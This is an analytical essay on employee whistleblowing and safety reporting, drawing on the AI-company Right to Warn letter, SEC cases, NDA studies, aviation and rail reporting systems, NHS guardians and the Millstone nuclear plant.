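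The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept because employees would judge for themselves when a channel had failed, and the company could not take back information once it was public. To limit this problem, the signatories proposed that staff first use an adequate anonymous channel where one existed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* questioned instead what the signatories were leaving out. The letter contained no new evidence of a specific danger, so it is better read as a proposal about contracts than as a safety report.

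OpenAI had met part of the letter's first request before the letter appeared, with its promise on vested equity. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to waive whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures. More recent disputes at AI companies, including several in 2026, have been more about dismissals than exit contracts.

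### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

The SEC complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, this prohibition includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement". *Jingle All the Way to the SEC* (DeFranco and Zinkil, 2023) explains that the rule also applies to privately held companies.

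The first case, in 2015, was against the defence contractor KBR, which had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. In 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over confidentiality agreements that hindered its clients from reporting to the SEC. This was then the largest penalty under the rule, according to the National Law Review.

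The investment firm Two Sigma required departing staff to disclose complaints they had already made. It later exempted reports to government agencies from the agreement, but the SEC found this inadequate because the exemption protected only future complaints, the National Law Review reported. An employee who had already gone to the SEC would still have had to reveal it.

In May 2026 Foot Locker settled for $148,000, about $1,000 for each agreement, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The company had removed the award waiver before SEC staff contacted it. The SEC treated the waiver as a violation whether or not Foot Locker had enforced it or the waiver had deterred anyone, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). Regulatory Oversight (2026) noted that the case was the first of its kind under the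 SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, after many under his predecessor.

The rule's advantage is that the SEC can act on a contract's wording alone, so nobody has to break the contract and risk a lawsuit to have it changed. But $1,000 per agreement is a weak deterrent for a large retailer, and the rule protects only reports to the SEC about securities violations. The cases show which terms companies had to remove, but not whether more employees made reports afterward.

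OSHA applies a similar principle to settlements of the retaliation claims it investigates. Since 2016 it has looked more closely at terms that restrict a person's right to report, according to Morgan Lewis' *OSHA Increases Scrutiny of Whistleblower Settlement Agreements* (2016).

### What workers disclosed after states limited NDAs

Better evidence on disclosure comes from laws in California (January 2019), New Jersey (March 2019) and Illinois (January 2020) that stopped employers from using employment contracts to hide certain kinds of unlawful conduct. California's law covered any unlawful act in the workplace and applied to existing contracts. New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Employers could still protect trade secrets.

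Sockin and colleagues studied about 3.7 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate employers from one to five stars. They could not see which reviewers had NDAs, so they used the share of workers with NDAs in each industry, which ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional services. If NDAs had been suppressing criticism, ratings should have fallen most in the industries where they were common. The design, called triple differences, compares this gap between industries in the three states with the same gap elsewhere. In this invented example, the figures are changes in average ratings:

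| | Industry with many NDAs | Industry with few NDAs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that passed a law | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| State that did not | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The estimated effect is −0.15 minus −0.05, or −0.10 stars. The method removes the effects of changes across a whole state, such as new harassment training, and of changes across an industry nationwide. The estimate could still be biased by something else that happened only in those three states and mainly in industries with many NDAs.

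In the 2022 working paper, the average employer rating fell by about 0.16 stars, or 4.7%, in an industry where 60% of workers had NDAs. The final version, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), found a fall of about 6%. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that mentions of harassment rose by 24% and that the section of each review on the employer's disadvantages became about 8% longer. The section on advantages did not change in length, so people were not simply writing more.

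Reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves. In the working paper, the share of critical reviewers who concealed their job title fell by about 23%. This suggests they feared retaliation less, though it does not show that employers retaliated less.

The laws also banned retaliation against employees who spoke out, so the effect of that ban cannot be separated from the effect of narrower contracts in this study. News coverage of NDAs accounted for 20% to 30% of the main effects. The increase in formal complaints was less certain. Sexual harassment charges to the federal anti-discrimination agency rose by 26%, but the rise in women's charges was not statistically significant. The rise in OSHA inspections prompted by complaints was not significant either, and it came a year late and overlapped with the pandemic.

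Holstead and colleagues studied the same laws and found more negative news about companies based in the three states and more articles citing employees. Financial news did not increase, which is consistent with the laws freeing people to discuss misconduct but not business secrets.

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, Cheng, Li and Yang found that whistleblowers prompted more OSHA inspections in states that limited NDAs, and that the inspected sites then had fewer injuries. But injuries rose at the same companies' sites in states without such laws.

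deHaan and colleagues examined laws in 13 states, many aimed mainly at sexual harassment, and found that injuries fell by about 6%. Hours worked also fell by about 4%, so the rate of injuries per hour may have fallen by only 2% or 3%. They compared sites in the affected states with the same companies' sites elsewhere. If injuries rose at the other sites, as Cheng and colleagues found, this comparison overstates the improvement. The laws very probably increased disclosure, but their effect on total harm is uncertain.

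The limits may also have drawbacks. Chen, Ma and Zhang's *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (2026) found that startups hired fewer women after states weakened NDAs, apparently because they saw a greater legal risk, though they also promoted more women. Employers' lawyers sometimes argue that cases are harder to settle without secrecy. But when Gough, a professor of labour relations, interviewed people about New Jersey's law, one defence lawyer said it had had virtually no effect on settlements, and a business owner had not heard of it.

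### Protecting real secrets

Companies have good reasons for confidentiality. A competitor who learns how a product works can copy it without paying for the research. Customers expect companies to protect their data. Disclosing an unrepaired security flaw could help an attacker. A thief who obtained an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model without its safeguards. Staff may also be less frank in internal debates if they expect colleagues to publish their remarks.

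William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines trade secrets as information that another organisation could use to replicate a system, weakening the company's competitive position. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no commercial advantage.

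A carve-out can let employees disclose more to certain recipients than to the public. Suppose a company's tests show that its AI model helps users attack power stations, and managers decide to release it anyway. The contract could let an employee give the full test results to a regulator, the board or the employee's own lawyer. The employee could also say publicly that the model had failed a safety test before release, but could not publish the attack instructions or the model's weights.

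The SEC cases suggest that such a carve-out should cover past and future reports, require neither notice nor permission, and let employees keep any award. It should also appear in plain language beside the confidentiality clause, because employees who don't notice the exception will be as cautious as if it didn't exist. Even a short public account of a failed test may harm the company unfairly if the employee has misunderstood the result. This is a good reason to make it easier to report to experts than to speak publicly, but only if the experts can act.

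### Contract terms that protect employees

A contract can also limit the employer through a just-cause term, which requires a good reason for a dismissal and normally makes the employer prove it to an arbitrator. The term is common in American union contracts, where the union helps to choose the arbitrator and represents the worker, unlike in most compulsory arbitration. It has long been used, but researchers have not isolated its effect on safety reporting. Johnson and colleagues found that court protection against dismissal still reduced injuries in unionised workplaces, so just-cause terms alone had probably not removed the problem.

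Written promises not to retaliate are common and have a poor record. Wells Fargo said it had zero tolerance for retaliation, and in Norway reprisals did not fall as more workplaces adopted whistleblowing procedures. Many American employers put such promises in handbooks with a disclaimer that they are not contracts. A signed promise that covers poor reviews and lost duties, and sets a sum the employer must pay for breaking it, would be easier to enforce, but this stronger version is mostly a proposal.

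Company-paid independent lawyers for employees who raise safety concerns are mainly a proposal. The lawyer would advise only the employee and keep their conversations secret from managers. This advice would be most useful before the employee makes a report, when the lawyer could explain which reports the law protects. A lawyer who relied on the company for regular work might be too cautious, so the employee should choose the lawyer and an outside fund should pay the bill.

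Letting shares continue to vest after dismissal would address the largest loss for many technology workers. OpenAI's 2024 promise covered shares that had already vested, but a dismissed employee normally loses unvested shares. Someone with a $2 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $750,000 if dismissed after 30 months. A contract could let the shares continue to vest if the company dismissed the employee within a year of a recorded safety concern, unless the company proved serious misconduct to an independent arbitrator.

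No study has tested this arrangement. The closest evidence comes from Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, who found that safety complaints increased after unemployment benefits rose. This suggests that people speak up more when they would lose less money if dismissed. Some employees who expected dismissal might raise a trivial concern to protect their shares, so the contract would need to require that employees honestly and reasonably believe there is a danger.

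## Protected incident reporting in aviation and rail

Contract terms like these would compensate an employee after a manager has retaliated, whereas aviation regulators and some railroads try to prevent retaliation. They hide the reporter's name from people who could impose a penalty, and they promise not to punish the mistake described in the report. Hospitals have borrowed parts of this approach under the name "just culture".

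In aviation and rail, the person who knows about a danger is often the person who made the error. A pilot who misreads an altitude, or a train crew that damages a switch, may be the only witness and could lose a licence by admitting the error.

### A pilot's report to NASA

The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Within four months it arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because pilots were more likely to confide in an agency that could not fine them or suspend their licences. By 2013 NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received more than 1.1 million reports.

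Suppose a pilot mistakenly climbs above her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA on a form with a strip for her name and contact details. According to NASA, the analysts who read the form are active and retired pilots, and retired controllers and mechanics. They may call her for more detail. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it to her without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that could identify her or the other people she mentions. The FAA's current rules, in *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), bar the agency from asking for the report or using it against her. The FAA states that nobody has breached confidentiality since NASA began running the reporting system.

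The pilot keeps the strip as proof that she reported. The FAA may learn about the same climb from another source, such as a controller. It can then still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

1. She broke the rule inadvertently.
2. The event was not a crime or an accident, and did not show that she lacked the competence to fly.
3. The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
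4. She can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

The third condition makes the immunity hard to use twice, because a finding counts even if it carried no penalty. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporter's name attached. Both kinds of report also go to the FAA.

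The immunity covers only the FAA's own penalties, so an airline that learned of the climb some other way could still discipline the pilot.

### Review by company, union and regulator

Many airlines are parties to joint programmes called Aviation Safety Action Programs. An employee reports to the airline's programme manager, who passes the report to a committee of company, union and FAA representatives. The committee decides whether the programme covers the report and what the airline should do about the problem. If it accepts the report, the employee receives the protection from enforcement that the parties have agreed.

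The rules on disagreement matter because the company has a seat on the committee that reviews reports. Under FAA (2000) guidance, the FAA's representative decided what to do when the committee could not agree about an apparent violation. The FAA (2002) later defined consensus as the voluntary agreement of all the representatives, so a company cannot simply outvote the union. The current guidance (FAA, 2020) lets the committee decide how to handle late reports.

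A joint committee can work out a remedy directly with the airline, while NASA can only pass on what it learns. But an employee who reports to the committee has to trust people who work for the same company.

Employees need to trust management more when it runs a reporting programme alone. Alaska Airlines had such a programme for staff not covered by the joint programmes, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. The employee's supervisor decided whether a report qualified, but the safety division had to agree to any refusal. Staff could lose protection for "a series of errors", which the airline defined as more than one.

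NASA's system has covered the whole United States since 1976, so researchers have no similar group of American pilots without it for comparison. Denmark and the American railroads adopted protected reporting later, and researchers know more about what changed there.

### Denmark's 2001 law

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why controllers were reluctant to report. At the time, Danish authorities could not promise to keep a pilot's report from the press or prosecutors. Parliament changed the law, and a new reporting system began in August 2001.

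Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes a law that made it illegal to fail to report or to disclose a report, and barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who filed it. GAIN Working Group E adds that controllers had to report within 72 hours to be immune from prosecution and discipline. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

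Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received about 15 reports from its controllers in the year before the law and 980 in the first year after it. Pilots' reports in Denmark also rose by more than 75%.

The increase from 15 to 980 reports exaggerates how much more willing air traffic controllers became to report the same kind of event. The earlier 15 were all losses of separation, meaning that aircraft came too close to each other. Reports of those rose to between 40 and 50, or about threefold. The other 930 or so concerned lesser events that controllers had not previously reported.

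The law gave controllers immunity in the same month that it made failing to report an offence, so nobody can tell how many reported because they felt safe and how many because they had to. Naviair also set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, who replied to each reporter when they received the report and again after analysing it.

The Danish figures measure only reporting, not accidents or how managers treated controllers who reported. The reports did help the authorities find hazards, including many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have entered a runway in use, and the authorities and service providers acted on these.

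### The railroad close-call programme

American railroads were a harder test because workers and managers had strong reasons to blame each other. Under a federal law of 1908, an injured railroad worker must prove that the railroad was negligent to receive compensation, and the amount depends on how the blame is divided. Locomotive engineers who break certain operating rules temporarily lose their certificates.

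The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, tried its Confidential Close Call Reporting System at four sites: parts of Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific and Amtrak, and New Jersey Transit. Workers reported close calls to an outside federal agency, first the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and later NASA. The agency's staff interviewed the worker, removed identifying details and sent the report to a team of managers, union members and a federal inspector. The team looked for causes and proposed remedies to senior managers. The regulator granted waivers that let railroads refrain from disciplining workers for the violations they reported.

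Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed each site for five years and disguised the sites' identities.

| Site | Derailments measured | Before | After | Change | Change at comparison site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caused by human error, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% |
| 2 | Caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison site |
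| 3 | All derailments in the yard, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% | No comparison site |
| 4 | Caused by human error, per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% | −39% |

Derailments fell by the same percentage at Sites 1 and 4, but only the fall at Site 1 is evidence that the programme worked. Site 1's comparison site belonged to the same railroad, had a similar number of staff and trains, and reported to the same senior manager, yet its derailments did not fall. If Site 1 had followed the same trend, its derailment rate would have risen to about 5.3. The actual rate was about 46% lower. At Site 4, derailments fell almost as much in the parts of the railroad without the programme.

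Site 4 is also a reason to doubt the results from Sites 2 and 3, which had no comparison site. Their derailments might have fallen without the programme too. The reduction at Site 3 was not statistically significant by the evaluators' standard. Use of the programme at Site 2 was uneven, so the "before" figure there includes seven later months in which nobody reported a damaged switch. Derailments rose again in those months, which supports a real effect, but the evaluators chose this comparison after learning how the site had used the programme.

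Even the Site 1 result has weaknesses. The site's derailment rate began at more than twice the comparison site's, so it had more room to improve, and another safety programme was running there for some of the time. The government research centre that led the evaluation had also helped set up the programme it was evaluating.

Injuries fell by 18% at Site 2 while the programme was heavily used, but did not improve at Sites 3 and 4. Few of the reports concerned injuries.

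Workers' views of their supervisors improved at every site. On a five-point scale, the average rating for supervisors' fairness rose from 2.4 to 2.8 at Site 1, from 2.6 to 2.8 at Site 2 and from 2.7 to 3.2 at Site 4. Ratings also rose at Site 3, which used its own survey. Ratings of how much the organisation cared about its employees did not change significantly at the three sites that used the common survey.

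The rise in trust is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest increase was at Site 4, where the programme worked worst and eventually ended, and nobody surveyed workers at the comparison sites. Supervisors may have been improving for other reasons.

Site 4 had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but safety there did not measurably improve. Many of its reports contained little detail, apparently because workers cared more about getting immunity than about explaining what had happened. Managers disciplined one worker over an offence connected with his report, and he was off work for six months. The share of workers willing to report fell from 82% to 62% at Site 4, while at Sites 1 and 2 it rose from about half to 83%. Among the unwilling workers at Site 4, 55% thought reporting was too much bother, 29% feared punishment and 23% expected nothing to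 change.

The closest measure of punishment was the number of disciplinary hearings, which fell by 39% at Site 3. Part of this fall was automatic, because the programme barred discipline for the violations it covered. And because the hearings concerned workers' mistakes, the fall does not show that managers retaliated less against people for raising concerns.

Neither of the two freight railroads stayed in the programme. Site 1, which had the best evidence of success, withdrew because it doubted that a national database would keep the site and its workers anonymous. By the 2019 report, all eight participating railroads carried passengers. A large freight railroad has since started a pilot, but the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) assesses how the railroad set up the pilot, not whether safety improved.

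### Which features seem to matter

Four features recur in these systems, though some lack one or two: a recipient outside the reporter's chain of command, removal of the reporter's identity, a stated immunity, and visible action on reports. Most systems introduced several of these together, so the data cannot separate the effects of each feature, though differences between the systems provide some clues.

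| System | Who receives the report | Is the identity removed? | What the reporter is protected from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, for aviation | An agency with no power to punish | Yes | FAA fines and suspensions, on four conditions |
| Joint airline programmes | The airline, then the joint committee | Not necessarily | Enforcement action, if the committee accepts the report |
| Denmark | The regulator and, for controllers, their employer | No, but disclosure is an offence | Prosecution and discipline |
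| US railroads | An outside federal agency | Yes, unless managers already know of the event | Discipline for the violations covered |

Anonymity does not seem essential when immunity is strong. Naviair's investigators knew which controllers had reported and interviewed them about serious events, yet reports rose sharply. Site 2's lower derailment rate also depended on workers identifying themselves. When a train runs through a switch set in the wrong position and damages it, the next train may derail. To avoid discipline, crews used to try to repair the switch themselves, sometimes badly. Under the programme, they could tell a supervisor at once and file a report without being punished, so qualified staff could make the repair.

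Immunity also has to be reliable. At Site 4, as at the other sites, reports went to an outside organisation and names were removed, but workers lost trust after they saw managers punish a colleague over something he had reported. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar loss of trust at other railroads, where workers reported events they believed the programme covered and then faced discipline because it did not.

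Limited evidence suggests that visible action helps. Union members helped carry out the remedies at the three sites where either derailments fell by more than could be immediately explained away or no comparison was possible, but not at Site 4. Four sites are too few to separate the effect of union involvement from that of the disputes over discipline. Ranney and colleagues also counted participants' belief in the programme's value as one sign that a site had run it well, so the rating already includes part of the result.

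The remedies were often modest. Multer and colleagues classified 232 and found that 43.5% were administrative, such as changes to procedures or training, and 27.2% were signs, notices and similar aids. Only 15.5% changed equipment or its design.

Removing identities delays reports and can make them less detailed. NASA normally holds a railroad report for at least 30 days so that managers cannot easily connect it with a recent event, and processing can take 90 days. It can send a warning about an urgent hazard within about five days. Reviewers complain that reports lack the details they need to find a cause, partly because workers leave them out and partly because NASA deletes them.

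### A team of six specialists

Anonymity works best when many people could have written the report. At very small railroads, Multer and colleagues found that managers could identify a reporter from the time of day or type of job, even after NASA had removed the name. The regulator is therefore testing review teams from outside the railroad.

The problem is worse when the report concerns a management decision. Suppose six specialists test the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. Their manager cuts the tests from six weeks to two and overrules the one specialist who objects in a meeting. She then reports the decision through a system like NASA's, which deletes her name, job title and the date.

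Only the six specialists knew about the shorter tests, so the manager would have a one-in-six chance (17%) of guessing the reporter at random. But he remembers that one of them objected at the meeting. If he thinks she is 10 times as likely to have reported as each of the other five, the probability that it was her is 10 out of 15, or 67%. If 1,000 employees had known about the decision, the same assumption would give a probability of only 1%.

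The remaining 33% is a danger for her too. If one of her colleagues filed the report, the manager will probably still blame her.

The receiver could better protect her identity by deleting the shutdown system and the length of the tests from the report. Readers would then learn only that some test was too short, which nobody could act on. Delaying the report by 30 days would also make her harder to identify, but the plant might have started up by then. Roger Boisjoly had less than a day to stop the Challenger launch, and the managers he argued with knew who he was.

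Immunity also does little to help the specialist. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence because it controls suspensions and the pilot has a known violation to forgive. The specialist has broken no rule. She fears that her manager will leave her out of meetings, rate her judgement poorly or choose her for the next redundancy, and an outside agency that receives reports does not control those decisions.

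The two reports also put different people at risk. A pilot who discloses that she flew at the wrong altitude mainly exposes herself, and the airline learns something useful with little harm to its managers. The specialist, by contrast, accuses the person who sets her duties. In the Australian survey, bad treatment by managers was more likely when a wrongdoer outranked the reporter.

Protected reporting can still bring some management failures to light. When the railroad teams analyse reports, they check whether pressure to keep trains moving had taken priority over safety, so a worker's account of a minor error can lead them to a bad schedule or an unrealistic target. This is most likely when many crews have the same problem and no report identifies its author. The specialist's warning concerns one decision that six people know about, and she will probably have to give her name to get it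 reversed in time.

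## Programmes to change how managers respond

When so few people could have written a warning that it can't be anonymous, the employee who gives it depends on how her managers react. Lack of support from managers is also the predictor of retaliation with the most evidence. Several organisations have therefore tried to change how managers respond. English hospitals gave staff an independent person to approach, American hospitals rewrote their disciplinary policies, a regulator put a nuclear plant under outside supervision, and many companies opened hotlines.

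### Guardians in English hospitals

In the 2000s, patients suffered appalling care at Mid Staffordshire, a trust (public body) that ran National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in central England. Staff had raised concerns, but managers often ignored them, and colleagues mistreated some of those who did. The UK government later asked Sir Robert Francis, the lawyer who had led the inquiries into the scandal, to review how the NHS treated staff who speak up. More than 19,500 staff answered his survey and he met over 300 people, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. In February 2015 he reported "truly shocking" cases of bullying and intimidation, according to the Institute of Employment Rights' *Report on whistleblowing in the NHS published* (2015).

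His main practical proposal was a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian in every trust, an employee whom staff can approach in confidence instead of their own manager. The guardian takes the concern to someone who can act on it, makes sure the person who raised it gets an answer, and watches for reprisals. The government made the post compulsory. Guardians can go directly to directors and the board, but they must follow existing procedures, and they work for the trust they may have to criticise. The National Guardian's Office, a small national body that began work in 2016, trained the guardians and collected figures on their cases. By March 2026 there were 1,519 registered guardians at 820 organisations, according to the office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026).

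*Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (Jones, Maben and colleagues, 2022), the main academic evaluation of the scheme, drew on telephone interviews with 87 guardians and close study of six trusts. Guardians had stopped some reprisals. In one case a deputy manager had broken the policy on time off to punish an employee for speaking up, and the guardian got the manager to put it right. Other cases ended less well. One guardian could only help an ostracised employee find a post in another part of the organisation. An employee elsewhere left her email open, and someone printed her messages to the guardian and gave them to the person she had complained about.

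The National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026) covers nine years. "Disadvantage" in the table means the employee felt they had suffered for speaking up.

| Year to March | Cases | Cases with disadvantage | Cases about patient safety | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7,087 | 361 (5.1%) | 32.0% | Not published |
| 2020 | 16,199 | 544 (3.4%) | 23.0% | 85.3% |
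| 2022 | 20,362 | 856 (4.2%) | 18.8% | 85.3% |
| 2024 | 32,167 | 1,285 (4.0%) | 18.7% | 79.8% |
| 2026 | 37,770 | 1,104 (2.9%) | 17.5% | 75.9% |

Staff took more than five times as many cases to guardians in 2026 as in 2018, and the share in which they reported disadvantage for speaking up fell by nearly half. After it fell to 2.9% in 2025, the health minister Zubir Ahmed called the figure "particularly encouraging" in the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). But the number of people who felt they had suffered this disadvantage tripled between 2018 and 2026.

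The share may also have fallen because the mix of concerns changed. Cases about patient safety nearly tripled, but cases about colleagues' behaviour and staff wellbeing came to make up most of the total. In the extreme case where only people who raised patient safety concerns suffered disadvantage, their rate would have been 16% in 2018 and 17% in 2026, so managers would have treated them no better. The published figures do not break down disadvantage by type of concern, so nobody outside the scheme can tell how realistic this case is.

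The share of cases involving disadvantage is also a poor measure of what happens after someone goes to a guardian. Some guardians told Jones and colleagues that employees had suffered reprisals after reporting to a manager, before they contacted a guardian. Guardians often heard nothing from people once a case had closed, so they could miss later reprisals. They also disagreed with some employees about what had happened. One employee believed that a manager had cancelled their holiday as punishment, but the guardian concluded that the employee had asked too late for the ward to find cover.

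Just over a quarter of cases produced feedback. Among those who replied, the share who said they would speak up again fell by about nine percentage points between 2020 and 2026. The share answering "no" stayed at about 3%, while the share answering "I don't know" rose from 6.5% to 14.3%.

The NHS staff survey is a better guide because it also covers people who never contact a guardian. In 2013, before the Francis review, 72% of staff were confident that it was safe to raise a concern, according to Rhodes's *Whistleblowers* (2015). In 2025, 71.1% felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice. The two questions may not have had identical wording, but there is no sign of a lasting improvement. Confidence did rise at first. An index combining four survey questions went from 75.5% in 2015 to 78.7% in 2019, but by 2025 the survey's score for speaking up had fallen to its lowest in five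 years.

In 2025, only 55.5% of staff trusted their organisation to act on a concern about clinical safety, about 16 points fewer than felt safe raising one. A decade earlier, Francis had also found that staff doubted speaking up would achieve anything.

This evidence does not prove that guardians failed. Every trust had to appoint one, so there were no trusts without guardians for comparison, and the pandemic also changed working conditions. Confidence might have fallen further without guardians.

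Jones and colleagues did not estimate the guardians' effect either. They concluded that guardians did such different jobs that comparisons between trusts were almost meaningless. At two of the six trusts the guardian worked full-time, while at another the guardian had less than a day a week. Guardians also counted cases in different ways. Most trusts had invested very little in the role, and many guardians had no time left after answering concerns to work on the causes. The criticism is unlikely to come from hostility, because the interviewees may have been unusually favourable to the scheme and one of the researchers sat on an advisory group for the National Guardian's Office.

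The National Guardian's Office had limited independence. NHS England, which runs the health service, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects it, paid for the office, according to the consultancy James and West. The office was also legally part of the Commission. In 2025 the government decided to close the office. Charlie Cassell, its director of operations, said in its *Speaking Up annual data report published* (2025) that guardians would need their organisations' continued support if staff were to speak up "without fear of detriment or futility". The office set its closure for June 2026, with NHS England taking over some of its work. The standard NHS contract for 2026/27 still requires trusts to provide a guardian, but guardians will lose a national body, separate from the health service's management, that trained them and reviewed how trusts treated them.

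### "Just culture" in American hospitals

Under a "just culture" policy, a hospital bases its response to a mistake on how the person behaved, not on how badly the patient was hurt. A nurse who gives the wrong drug because two vials look alike has made an honest error, so the hospital should support her and change the labels. A nurse who skips a check because everyone on the ward skips it needs coaching. A nurse who treats patients while drunk has been reckless and should face discipline. Staff who trust managers to make these distinctions should be more willing to report their own mistakes.

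*An Assessment of the Impact of Just Culture* (Edwards, 2018) compared hospitals' answers about the policy with their staff's ratings of safety culture and with public measures of quality. The ratings came from a survey that the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) designed for hospitals. One group of the survey's questions covers "nonpunitive response to error", meaning whether staff think managers hold mistakes against them.

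Of the 270 hospitals that answered, 211 (79%) had adopted just culture, according to Physician's Weekly (2018). Ratings of nonpunitive response had not improved. Edwards also found no statistically significant link between just culture and public measures of safety. In 2018 nonpunitive response was still the weakest area of the survey nationally, with 47% of answers favourable.

One explanation is that hospitals adopted the policy without changing what managers did. Respondents at only 33 hospitals rated its effect as strongly positive, and those hospitals had somewhat better procedures for reviewing clinicians' work. This fits the idea that a few hospitals took the policy seriously, but one person's opinion may reflect their enthusiasm more than what happens on the ward.

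The policy also leaves managers to judge whether a nurse was careless or reckless, and a manager who dislikes her can choose the harsher label. The same shortcut looks worse to a manager who knows that a patient died. Staff who see colleagues disciplined under the new rules may notice little difference from the old ones.

The wording of the survey may partly explain this result. For example, the original questions asked whether staff worried that mistakes would go into their personnel files. A hospital that follows just culture will still record reckless behaviour, so a nurse there could reasonably say yes. AHRQ's *Updating the Hospital Survey and Nonpunitive Response to Error* describes plans to rewrite these questions to reflect just culture. The survey may therefore have missed a real improvement, although a policy that made staff feel much safer should have changed the results even on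 an imperfect measure.

The comparison is limited because only 59 hospitals had not adopted the policy, and because hospitals with the worst blame problems may have been the most eager to adopt it. Following the same hospitals before and after adoption would have dealt with the second problem, but Edwards did not do this.

Newer evidence is slightly more favourable but comes from people with an interest in the result. The ICE Community, a professional website, reported an analysis of two decades of AHRQ survey data by staff of ECRI, a patient safety organisation, and The Just Culture Company, which sells training in the approach. They found modest gains, with about 60% of healthcare workers now taking a favourable view of how their organisation responds. AHRQ changed its questions during that time, so part of the gain may come from the wording. AHRQ's webcast *Using Just Culture To Improve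 Hospital SOPS Results* presents a health system that credits its programme with better scores, but such events seldom include hospitals whose scores stayed the same.

In the same analysis of 12 industries, aviation, policing and emergency medical services were among the most punitive towards human error, and healthcare was among the least. Aviation also has the best-known confidential reporting system, so an industry can protect reports about errors without its managers becoming more forgiving.

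Even a successful just culture policy would only partly address retaliation. It covers how managers should treat someone who made a mistake, but gives them no instructions about a nurse who has made no mistake and warns that her ward has too few staff.

### Millstone and the nuclear regulator

In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owner of the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut to change how managers treated employees who raised safety concerns, and refused to let any of the three reactors restart until the owner had done so. This went much further than any hospital regulator had gone.

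The reactors had shut down between November 1995 and March 1996, one for refuelling and two because of faults in safety equipment. By then employees had been taking an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, which suggested they did not trust the company to deal with their concerns. The company's own reviewers had found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996).

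*Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) lists reviews from 1991, 1995 and January 1996 that had reported much the same problems to the company's managers. The company already had a programme for employees' concerns, with three or four full-time staff.

In May 1996 the NRC had published a policy statement on what it calls a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation. The policy stated what the regulator expected of every nuclear plant, and the October order made this a requirement at one of them. The company had to write a plan, hire an outside organisation that the NRC approved, and let that organisation report to the NRC and the company at the same time.

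The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, whose staff had never worked on Millstone. To reduce any incentive to please the client, the contract barred the firm from other work for the owner for a year after the order ended. The consultants interviewed workers, investigated alleged reprisals and had made about 111 recommendations by March 1998. The company expanded its concerns programme to about 25 people and trained all its supervisors.

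Retaliation continued for a time after the consultants arrived. In summer 1997 managers disciplined staff linked to the training department, which led to allegations of retaliation. They also punished two contractors who worked on valves, but the company later judged this punishment inappropriate and reversed it. The company then created a board of senior managers to examine every written reprimand, suspension, demotion and dismissal before it took effect. The board's main task was to check whether a proposed punishment might be retaliation or might frighten other employees into silence.

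Callan, the NRC's executive director, gave the number of concerns for each year.

| | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised with the company | 96 | 199 |
| Share that proved justified | 55% | 55% |
| Allegations made to the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Share of closed allegations that proved justified | 28% | 20% |

Concerns raised inside the company doubled, and just as large a share of them proved justified, which suggests that the increase was not simply a rise in trivial complaints. Employees also became more likely to choose the company over the regulator. For every three concerns they took to the NRC, they took about four to the company in 1996 and about eight in 1997, though some people probably went to both.

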